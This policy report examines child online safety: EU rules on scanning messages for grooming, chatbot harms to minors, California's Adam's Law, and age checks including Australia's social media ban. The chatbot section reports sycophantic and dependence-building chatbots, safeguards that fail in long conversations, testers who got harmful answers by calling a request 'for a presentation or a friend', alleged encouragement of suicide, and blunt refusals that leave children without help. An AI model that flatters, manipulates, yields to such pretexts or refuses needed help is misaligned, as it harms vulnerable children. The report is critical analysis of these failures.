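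However, waiting for more messages delays protection. In point 4i of the Joint Statement, the signers want platforms to identify people who harm children "at an earlier stage", but a system that acts only after three suspicious messages lets the child receive all three. A classifier that needs the complete conversation may raise the alarm after the harm is done.

### Should platforms have to search private messages?

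The Joint Statement asks platforms to detect grooming (4i) but doesn't say whether this includes searching private messages. It adds that any restrictions should take account of children's privacy and freedom of expression. According to the text published by ITU, it also recommends encryption as one way to protect children's personal data (5c). A platform could follow both points by monitoring account behaviour and public comments, so neither side of the dispute over searching private messages can claim the Joint Statement's support.

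The best argument for searching messages is that it may be the only way to find a groomer nobody suspects. The child may think of him as a friend, or be too ashamed to tell anyone. Police also rely heavily on what companies find. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that Europol, the EU's police agency, processed 1.1 million files from NCMEC for 24 European countries in 2025. When the EU's legal basis for voluntary searches lapsed in 2026, nearly 250 child rights organisations warned of the consequences, according to Digital Watch's *EU lapse in child safety rules raises concerns*.

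In 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would make detection mandatory. Some child-protection groups have since asked for less. In December 2025, a coalition of child rights advocates asked the EU to let companies search voluntarily for all kinds of abuse, including grooming, with no end date, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

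Opponents reply that a large number of files doesn't show how many children the searches protected. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, points out in *Chat control evaluation report* that the European Commission itself called the available data "insufficient" to judge whether the searches are proportionate. Meta's reported error rate of 0.12 per cent, for instance, counts only decisions that it reversed after users appealed, so people who were wrongly flagged but didn't appeal were counted as correctly flagged. The missing data doesn't prove that the searches fail, but governments should have better evidence before they permanently allow companies to search everyone's messages.

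The strongest case against scanning comes from computer scientists. By 1 December 2026, 594 researchers had signed an open letter to the EU institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). They write that the technology for detecting abuse material and grooming is unreliable, that an error rate of a few per cent would expose millions of people's private information, and that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent users. They compare general scanning to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes. They argue that companies should analyse only the messages of suspects identified by a judicial authority.

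The arithmetic supports the critics on grooming, since even an error rate of 0.1 per cent would produce a million false alarms for every billion messages scanned. They are less convincing on known images. Google told the European Commission that its reviewers rejected only 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in 2024. But such accuracy depends on a careful cut-off for what counts as a match, as Amazon showed when it sent NCMEC more than a million false reports.

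Searching only suspects' messages requires grounds for suspicion, which account behaviour and children's reports can often provide. A sensible compromise would let a platform use these to pick out a small number of accounts, then require a judge's approval before it searches their messages for grooming. This would miss some offenders whom a general search would catch, but it would leave almost everyone else's messages unsearched.

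### Encrypted messages

With end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys, so the company that carries a message can't read it. To search these messages, software on the phone would have to check them before encryption or after decryption, which is called client-side scanning.

Supporters of client-side scanning argue that it leaves encryption intact, and that without it a law on detection would not reach some of the most popular messaging apps. Cryptographers reply that encryption is of little use if a program examines each message before it leaves the phone. In a 2021 paper that *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* cites, security researchers argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. A government could also order companies to scan for other content once the software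 is in place. Children need confidential messages too, for example to tell a friend or a counsellor about violence at home.

The cryptographers have the better argument, at least on grooming. A phone can compare pictures with a fixed list of known abuse images, but to find grooming it would have to interpret everything its owner writes and receives, and this would produce false alarms. The company also still has much of the traffic data when messages are encrypted, so it can notice an adult who contacts many children they don't know.

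### The EU rules at the end of 2026

EU law protects the confidentiality of private messages, and since December 2020 this protection has covered messaging apps and webmail. A temporary regulation from 2021 exempted companies that chose to search for child sexual abuse. The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 would have replaced that regulation with a permanent law that included client-side scanning of encrypted messages. Both the European Parliament and, after years of negotiations, the member states rejected such scanning (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026, "EU Council apparently wants to use tricks for more surveillance"). In November 2025 the member states also dropped the explicit obligation for companies to scan all private messages.

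The temporary exception then expired on 3 April 2026. The Parliament had supported a shorter and narrower extension than the European Commission wanted, but it could not agree with the member states in time, according to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires*. The next day, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would continue their searches anyway.

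A new regulation restored the exception in July, and it will apply until 3 April 2028. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection* notes that the Parliament added an amendment excluding end-to-end encrypted messages. Companies in the EU may therefore search unencrypted messages for grooming if they meet the regulation's conditions, but this law doesn't require them to.

The permanent law was still unfinished in early December. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* ("Negotiations on chat control enter decisive phase"; Meister, 2026) describes the central question as whether companies may choose to scan all users or must scan suspects. At least nine member states want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable from 18 November. France and Hungary call the inclusion of grooming a red line. The Parliament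 wants to limit searches to known material in individual users' messages, with a judge's approval.

The Parliament's last condition would protect privacy very well, but it would stop a company from searching for grooming even in the messages of someone several children had reported, unless another law allowed it. The police would have to investigate with their ordinary powers.

The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. But a document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which was chairing the member states' negotiations, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary searches. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* ("Civil society warns of expanded surveillance") (Reuter, 2026) reports the German Bar Association's warning that this could open the way to client-side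 scanning. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next round of negotiations was due on 8 December. If that round fails, the temporary rules will still apply until 2028, which gives the negotiators time to resolve the issue.

The EU has moved faster on criminal law than in its separate negotiations on scanning. In June 2026, the member states and the Parliament reached a provisional deal to update the rules on child sexual abuse offences, according to EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* (2026).

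### Protecting children without reading their messages

Some measures avoid most of this dispute. In point 4d, the signers ask for designs that limit children's exposure to inappropriate contact as well as content. To do this, a platform can block messages from strangers to children's accounts by default, and hide children's photographs and friend lists from people they don't know. These settings also work in encrypted apps. Hiding photographs also gives an extortionist less material for making a fake.

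Such defaults won't stop an offender who already knows the child, and they won't protect a child who has claimed to be an adult. They also make it harder for, say, a gay teenager in a small town to meet others like him online. Older teenagers should therefore be able to relax some settings, which fits the Convention's idea of evolving capacities.

Warnings on the child's device can help at a later stage. Apple's Communication Safety feature checks pictures on the device, blurs those that seem to contain nudity, and warns the child before they view or send them. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, quotes a reader who points out that this feature protects children from nude images, while the EU proposal aims to catch adults who share abuse material. This difference matters for privacy because the device can warn the child without sending anything to the company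 or the police. But an offender who has a fake image doesn't need the child to send a real one, so these warnings mainly help against the older kind of extortion, which relies on real pictures.

An easy way to report a threat is probably the most useful measure for a child who has received one. Reporting also works with encryption, since the child's phone can send the company a copy of the conversation. The child should be able to report in a few taps, block the account without losing the evidence, and reach a trained person quickly. The form should make clear that fake pictures count too, because a child who thinks they don't may not ask for help.

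## Do chatbots expose children to harmful content and unhealthy attachment?

Chatbots have given dangerous advice to testers posing as 13-year-olds, and some teenagers have become very attached to them. It is much less clear how often this happens to ordinary users, or how much lasting harm it does. In the Joint Statement, as published by ITU, point 4a covers harmful content, including material promoting self-harm, drug use and eating disorders, and point 4f covers emotional attachment. Point 4d protects children's access to age-appropriate information.

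### How many children use AI, and for what?

At least 20 million children in ten countries have used AI, according to UNICEF's *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (2026). The countries were Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia. The researchers surveyed 12- to 17-year-olds and their parents and scaled up the results, as they did for the figure of 1.2 million deepfake victims, which comes from the same research project.

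The "three times faster" in the title compares the shares of children and parents who had ever used AI at one moment, so it doesn't show how quickly either group is taking up AI. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) shows that these shares were 38 per cent of the children and 12 per cent of the parents on average. The surveys ended in early 2025, so both percentages are probably much higher now.

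Most of this use is fairly harmless. Of the children who used AI, 60 per cent had used it for homework and 11 per cent had asked it for advice about something that worried them. UNICEF's statement gives the second figure as "1 in 10" children, but this counts only children who use AI. The share of all children surveyed is roughly 4 per cent, which still represents more than two million children. In six of the ten countries, asking AI for advice was more common among parents than among children.

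American figures are newer and fairly similar. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* describes a Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, in which 64 per cent had used a chatbot and more than a quarter used one daily. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which covers autumn 2025, reports that 16 per cent had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice. Among adults in February 2026, 10 per cent had sought emotional support or advice from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

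Many news stories cite a much larger figure from Common Sense Media, a campaign group that rates media and technology for families. Its *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72 per cent of American teenagers had done so by the spring of 2025. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that the survey defined companions broadly, including ChatGPT and other general chatbots if teenagers used them as "digital friends or characters". The 72 per cent is hard to reconcile with Pew's later finding that only 64 per cent had used any chatbot. Some of the teenagers in the first survey probably counted ordinary use of ChatGPT.

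The group also reported a narrower, more informative result, that about a third of teenagers had used AI for social purposes such as friendship, role play, romance or practising conversation. A similar share found these conversations at least as satisfying as talking to their real friends.

In a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, 86 per cent used AI (Common Sense Media, 2026). *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of these users, and 42 per cent of daily users, found it hard to stay away from AI. Children who find it hard to stay away will use AI more often, so this doesn't show that daily use creates dependence. The survey company recruited the children through their parents, and children who expected a parent to see their answers may have left out the more embarrassing ones.

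### Why a chatbot might be bad company

One cause is how developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot, which involves training it on people's ratings of its answers. People tend to prefer answers that take their side, so this training rewards agreement and the model learns to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. If a girl writes that all her friends secretly hate her, a sycophantic model may sympathise with her for having such awful friends when it should ask what happened.

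*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for Californian lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a Stanford study of sycophantic AI. AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people's answers did. After a single exchange with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to take responsibility in a quarrel and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted such models more and wanted to use them again, which gives companies that track how many users return a reason to keep their models sycophantic.

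Companion chatbots add a persona and a memory. The persona is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that tells the model to write as a particular character. The memory consists of saved facts about the user, which the software inserts into later conversations so the chatbot can ask on Tuesday how Monday's maths test went. A child can look forward to such questions even when they know the chatbot is a program.

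Long conversations can also weaken a chatbot's safeguards. The model writes each answer by continuing the conversation so far, and after several hundred messages of despairing role play, the most likely continuation is more of the same. Safety training works against this, but developers have mostly tested it on short exchanges. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This weakness is serious because lonely or distressed children probably have some of the longest conversations.

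A company that sells subscriptions or advertising makes more money when people keep using its chatbot. It can encourage them to stay with notifications, or with a character that sounds hurt when the user says goodnight. The attorneys general of 42 US states wrote to several AI developers calling such designs "dark patterns", which undermine users' control over their own choices.

### What testers posing as teenagers found

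The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT in 2025 for its report *Fake Friend*. Its researchers opened accounts posing as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. ChatGPT refused some requests, but often answered them when the researchers said the information was for a presentation or a friend. The researchers then sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's developer interface, and classed 53 per cent of the 1,200 answers as harmful.

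The test clearly showed that the safeguards could fail. But the researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble, so the 53 per cent figure doesn't measure how often children's conversations go wrong. The developer interface also gave the model no sign that the user was supposed to be 13. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since then, so researchers should repeat the test on the current ones.

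Common Sense Media reached a similar verdict after testing the companion apps Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. It found that they easily produced sexual material and advice that could be deadly if followed (Common Sense Media (2025)), and concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. Its researcher Michael Robb reports in slides that Meta's chatbot promoted harmful content, pretended to be a real person and helped teenagers plan dangerous activities. Because the group also campaigns for stricter laws, independent tests would be useful too, but its findings agree with what some users report. About a third of teenagers who had used AI companions said that something the chatbot said or did had made them uncomfortable.

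### Does using them make children lonelier?

Tests show what a chatbot will write, but not how it affects children who read it. To measure those effects, researchers need to compare similar people who use chatbots differently, ideally by assigning their chatbot use at random.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025), from MIT and OpenAI, reports the best-known trial. In it, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much time to spend, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The randomised factors, voice and topic, had smaller and more mixed effects.

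*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025), however, found that talking to an AI companion relieved adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The two results are compatible, since a conversation can cheer someone up for the evening even if regular use keeps them from seeing friends. But neither study shows that regular use has this effect.

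*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13 per cent had asked AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93 per cent of those found the advice helpful. But the Stanford study shows that people also like sycophantic answers, so the respondents' satisfaction doesn't establish that the advice was good.

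Neither trial included children, who may become attached more easily than adults or get bored sooner. UNICEF Innocenti calls the emerging evidence on AI and child development "concerning but still patchy", which seems right. Companies could improve the evidence cheaply. They already test new features on randomly chosen users, so they could switch off memory for a random half of their teenage users, ask both groups about sleep, mood and friends some months later, and publish the results. An outside ethics board should approve the plan first.

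### The lawsuits

The first prominent case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. She alleged that he had become isolated from reality during months of sexualised conversations with a chatbot modelled on a character from "Game of Thrones", and that the chatbot had encouraged him to take his own life. Associated Press (2026) describes screenshots in which it told him, in his final moments, that it loved him and urged him to "come home".

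A federal judge refused to dismiss the case on constitutional free speech grounds, but it never went to trial. On 7 January 2026, twelve days before the launch of the Joint Statement, a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A settlement doesn't establish whether the allegations are true.

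The main case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT advised him on how to take his own life (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). They are suing for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. OpenAI denies causing his death. In its November 2025 reply to the court, the company said that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

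In early 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped this case with twelve others, some of them about adults (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). One of the newer suits is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of good character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

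Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main claim is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent. The main claim may be easier to prove than the families' claims, because a state can show that an advertisement was misleading without showing why a particular child died.

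No judge or jury has decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths, and the question is hard to answer even with complete transcripts. If about two thirds of teenagers use chatbots, about two thirds of those who die by suicide will have used one even if chatbots have no effect. Transcripts are better evidence than use alone because they can show that a chatbot encouraged a child who was in danger, but they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Companies and legislatures don't need to wait for an answer before acting to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide.

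### Do the safeguards work?

The oldest safeguard is a reminder that the chatbot isn't a person. Character.AI displayed one above Setzer's conversations, telling users that everything its characters said was made up. One case can't show that such reminders are useless, but most teenagers already know that a chatbot isn't a person. Reminders to take a break are probably also weak, because a child can dismiss them with a tap. A hard time limit should be more effective, although a child can get around it by opening a different app.

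Crisis referral means giving a helpline number when a user mentions suicide. Every chatbot should do this, since it is easy to do and some children will call. But the Raine case suggests that it isn't enough. Even if ChatGPT told Raine to seek help more than 100 times, as OpenAI says, the referrals didn't prevent his death. A better system would detect when a user keeps returning to the subject, stop the role play and try to bring in a person.

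Since September 2025, parental controls have let parents link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's, set hours when the chatbot is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. These controls only help children whose parents set them up. In UNICEF's ten countries, at least three quarters of parents had never used AI, and in the American survey of 2026 more than four in ten children said no parent had talked to them about AI safety. The children who most need help may well be those whose parents are least likely to link an account.

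Teenage modes avoid this problem by applying stricter rules automatically, for example against romantic role play. They depend on the company knowing which users are teenagers. They also depend on the model still following the rules after hundreds of messages, so testers should try long conversations too.

Character.AI went furthest, announcing in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters and leave them with more limited features. This should prevent new attachments on that app. But some of its users will have moved to other chatbots, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and a teenager who has regularly confided in a character may be distressed to lose it. A company that introduces such a ban should give notice, let users save their conversations and direct them to people who can help.

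### The laws at the end of 2026

California has the most detailed rules. Its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

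In 2025 lawmakers also passed AB 1064, which would have stopped companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. He promised a replacement, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

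The text of the new law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is much more specific than the old one.

| Subject | SB 243, since January 2026 | Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the protections for minors | Users the company knows are minors | Everyone, unless the company determines users' ages |
| Time | A reminder to take a break every three hours | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits |
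| Memory and notifications | No rule | Off by default, with some leeway on memory from age 16 |
| Suicide risk | A referral to a crisis service, for users of any age | Also an alert to a linked parent or a direct line to a helpline, if the danger is imminent |
| Sex and romance | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit material | Also reasonable measures against expressing romantic interest in a child |
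| Flattery and dependence | No rule | Reasonable measures against excessive praise, claims to have feelings, and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support |

Adam's Law comes close to putting points 4a and 4f into practice. It requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, disordered eating, and drug or alcohol use, nearly the same subjects as in 4a. The Californian lawmakers also listed things a chatbot shouldn't say, such as that it has a special relationship with the child or that the child needs to come back soon, so they mostly didn't have to define unhealthy attachment. An auditor can check for those statements without judging how attached a child feels.

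Companies must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot. They face penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue.

The law has some weak points. The daily limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a child can spend two hours with one company's chatbot and then switch to another's. Independent audits aren't required until 2029, and companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers most specialised companion apps, including some of the riskiest.

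Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap. It repeals SB 243's special rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement rules only start on 1 July. Between those dates, California will apparently not require the three-hourly reminders or the measures against sexual content for minors under either law. The general duty to have a suicide protocol will continue. With so many lawsuits pending, companies would be foolish to switch off the other protections in the meantime, and the legislature could still close the gap.

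Business groups objected to earlier drafts of the law. CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) complained that some duties seemed to apply to adult users, even though the law is about children. Those duties can still apply to adults under the final version, because a company that doesn't determine its users' ages has to treat everyone as a child. Adults may then have to prove their age to get a chatbot that remembers them.

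Other places have narrower rules. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they aren't talking to a person. Colorado passed a law in 2026 that requires chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, as Eichen and Leong mention. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban could cover an extremely manipulative companion chatbot, but a regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the harm.

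### Children who have nobody else to ask

The main argument against blunt refusals is that a child who is refused may not ask anyone else. If a thirteen-year-old who has been cutting herself asks a chatbot how to clean the wound, a filter that blocks every mention of self-harm will refuse, and she may be too ashamed to tell her parents, or afraid of them. Newsom argued more broadly, in a veto message quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* analysis, that children can't prepare for a world full of AI by being kept away from it.

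The usual reply is that a chatbot is a poor substitute for help from a person. It can't visit a child, it may agree with her worst thoughts, and the comfort it gives may delay her from telling someone who can help. She can also turn to helplines and school counsellors, and a refusal that includes a number to call still gives her a way to get help. Common Sense Media's advice that no minor should use AI companions rests partly on this kind of reasoning.

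The reply is convincing about companion chatbots that play a boyfriend or a best friend, but not about her question. The chatbot should tell her how to clean the wound and when to see a doctor, ask whether she is safe, give her a helpline, and help her work out which adult to tell and what to say. It should refuse anything that would help her hurt herself more. Human counsellors answer much the same way, and a model can learn to do it.

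Adam's Law leaves room for such an answer. It allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and "other unsafe circumstances", and it requires measures to stop chatbots from discouraging a child from talking to an adult. But a company can pay heavily for a harmful answer and normally pays nothing for an unhelpful refusal, so its lawyers will tend to prefer refusals. Regulators could correct this by having auditors test each chatbot with requests it should refuse and with messages like those from children who need an answer, then publish how often it fails on each.

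## Should children be kept out by age checks and bans?

Nobody knows yet whether keeping children off social media would make them safer or happier, because no country is known to have succeeded in doing so. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts since December 2025, but most of them still use the platforms. For AI products, a protected version for children looks more promising than a ban, though it usually needs age checks too.

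The Joint Statement is cautious about both age checks and bans. It suggests that states consider requiring age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age or age range), but only where it is necessary and proportionate (paragraph 4c in the text published by ITU). It also says restrictions should not keep children from information suited to their age (4d).

The signers don't recommend a ban on children's accounts. But in his UN News article on the Joint Statement, Lennon describes the Australian law under the heading "Australia leads the way", so readers could easily mistake the ban for UN policy.

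### Four ways to check an age

Checking an identity document is the most accurate method, because the document states a date of birth. The user uploads a picture of it, and the platform or a contractor often compares it with a selfie. This gives a company the user's name and a picture of their face, which thieves can steal. Many sixteen-year-olds, refugees and poor adults have no passport or driving licence, so a rule that accepted only documents would shut out many people who are old enough.

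Face estimation needs no identity document. A model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age from a selfie, which the company can then delete. But it can't reliably separate people just under the age limit from those just over it, because they look alike. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of its estimates within two years of the true age, a cut-off of 16 would let in 7 per cent of children who have just turned 13 and 31 per cent of those who have just turned 15. It would also block 31 per cent of people who have just turned 17. Raising the cut-off to 18 would let in only 7 per cent of those who have just turned 15, but it would block 69 per cent of those who have just turned 17.

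Those rates are invented, but the problem is real. The Australian government tested age assurance before the ban, and a Meta spokesperson quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) said the trial had found "natural error margins" around the age of 16. Results in everyday use look poor. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Pureprofile in which only 31 per cent of children had ever had a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16.

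A platform can also infer age from behaviour. Meta's software scans posts, profiles and captions for clues such as birthday parties or school grades, according to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Users don't have to do anything, but the company has to analyse everyone's posts, including adults'. This fits badly with the Joint Statement's advice to collect only necessary data. This method also works poorly on new accounts, which have no history to analyse.

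The last method moves the check to the phone or the app store. Someone, perhaps a parent setting up the phone, establishes the user's age once, and each app then receives only a signal such as "under 16". Meta wants a single signal like this, and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, has welcomed Google's plan to add age assurance to its app store. Meta's proposal would spare Meta much of the work by passing it to Apple and Google. It would still be better for privacy than sending a passport to ten companies. But it would give Apple and Google even more control over which apps people can use, and it works badly for families who share a phone, since the signal describes the phone's owner rather than the person using it.

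No age-check method avoids the privacy problem completely. Inside Privacy reports that two British regulators acknowledge that every method processes personal data, and say that a company's choice of method must be necessary and proportionate to the risk. The Global Online Safety Regulators Network's *Position Statement Age Assurance and Online Safety Regulation* (2026) adds that a method should be accurate in actual use, which is a harder test than a laboratory trial because children can try to get around the check, for example by using an older brother's face.

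### Twenty in, forty out

Even a fairly good age check can let in children who are under age and block people who are old enough. If 200 of a platform's 1,000 users are under age and the check passes 10 per cent of them, 20 children get in. If it wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the other 800, it shuts out 40 people who are old enough. The check wrongly blocks twice as many people as it wrongly admits, although its error rate is half as high for those who are old enough, because there are four times as many of them.

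The balance is worse on a service with few children. If only 20 of the 1,000 users are under age, the same check lets in 2 of them and wrongly blocks 49 of the other users. Almost three quarters of the 67 people it blocks are therefore old enough to use the service. A gambling site might reasonably accept this, since an adult loses little by having to prove their age there, but it would be unreasonable for an encyclopedia or a homework chatbot.

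People wrongly blocked by an age check need a way to appeal, usually with an identity document. An adult with a passport can do this in five minutes, but a sixteen-year-old without one may lose the account. An overall error rate doesn't show which groups the errors affect most, so regulators should ask companies for error rates by age, ethnicity and disability, and for the share of appeals that succeed.

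### Australia's ban

The Australian law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. The regulator, eSafety, applies the law to ten services: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Its *Platforms on notice to comply with Social Media Minimum Age* lists services that the regulator considers outside the law, including WhatsApp, Discord, Roblox and YouTube Kids. Children may still watch whatever a platform shows to people without an account.

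Companies removed access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. This first official figure doesn't show how many children lost access. There are only 2.5 million Australians aged 8 to 15, as the regulator's head, Julie Inman Grant, pointed out in a post quoted by Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance law prompts removal of 4.7M underage accounts*, so many children must have had several accounts, some of them probably unused. By early March, companies had blocked more than 310,000 further accounts, eSafety (2026) reported.

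Surveys are more informative. *Early days, early insights* (eSafety, 2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, just before or around the start of the ban and again about three months later.

| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
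| Children who used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware of their child's social media use, among those whose child had used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents who support the law | 68.6% | 68.1% |

About 13 per cent of the children lost or gave up all their accounts on the restricted platforms, but most of them kept using the platforms without an account. Only 3 per cent of all the children went from having an account to not using the platforms at all. Some children may not have told the researchers about their accounts once the law forbade them, so the real fall may have been even smaller.

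Much of the remaining use is legal, however, because anyone can watch videos on YouTube, by far the most popular platform in the survey, without an account. The figure in news reports, that over 80 per cent of children "still use" restricted platforms, therefore includes legal use. About 70 per cent of the children who had an account before the ban still had at least one afterwards, which is a better measure of evasion.

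Most of these children hardly needed to evade anything. Half of those who still had an account said a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age, 37 per cent had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18 per cent said a platform's check had got their age wrong. Fewer used tricks such as make-up or someone else's identity document (12 per cent), had help from a parent (11 per cent) or used software that hides their location (7 per cent). eSafety blames the platforms for inaction, which seems largely fair. However, a platform that had wrongly judged from a child's posts that they were old enough would also have had no reason to ask. eSafety also enforces the law it is evaluating, though academics from Stanford and elsewhere reviewed the work.

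An independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), came to similar conclusions. It followed 408 Australians who were aged 12 to 16 when the ban began. After three months, more than 85 per cent of the under-16s still used restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Between 15 and 19 per cent reported using a fake account.

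The researchers compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it to isolate the effect of the law. The two groups are otherwise very similar, so a sudden jump in social media use at 16 would probably be due to the ban. They found no clear jump, but they had planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16. The ban may therefore have had a modest effect, but the study can't confirm it.

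Neither study shows that the ban has made children happier so far. In the regulator's survey, sleep, self-esteem, distress and general wellbeing all stayed the same. Of the children surveyed, 65 per cent said the law had not affected them, 20 per cent reported a negative effect and 12 per cent a positive one. These results don't show that a ban can't work, because most of the children who were supposed to lose their accounts still had them.

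The government has responded by pushing for stricter enforcement. In October, the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the regulator was preparing to take Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to court. Stanciuc reported on 20 October that the regulator had not yet filed a case. Meta says it has removed access to more than 750,000 accounts.

### Other countries, and chatbots

Several governments have acted without waiting for the results. According to Barnes and colleagues, the British government announced plans in June 2026 for a similar limit at 16 with additional restrictions, and France's National Assembly has passed one at 15. They also list proposals in Slovenia, Poland, Spain, Denmark and Malaysia. The news aggregator Particle News reports that France's Senate has backed a revised version, that Austria plans a limit of 14, and that Indonesia has begun to enforce one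 of 16. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in the medical journal eClinicalMedicine, also mentions Greece.

Australia's age limit hardly applies to AI. None of the ten restricted services is a stand-alone chatbot, so under this law a thirteen-year-old who isn't allowed an Instagram account can still talk to a companion chatbot for hours. The limit affects a chatbot only if it is part of a restricted platform and requires an account there. California's Adam's Law lets children use chatbots but restricts how the chatbots may interact with them. The strictest exclusion so far, Character.AI's ban on open-ended conversations for under-18s, was the company's own decision.

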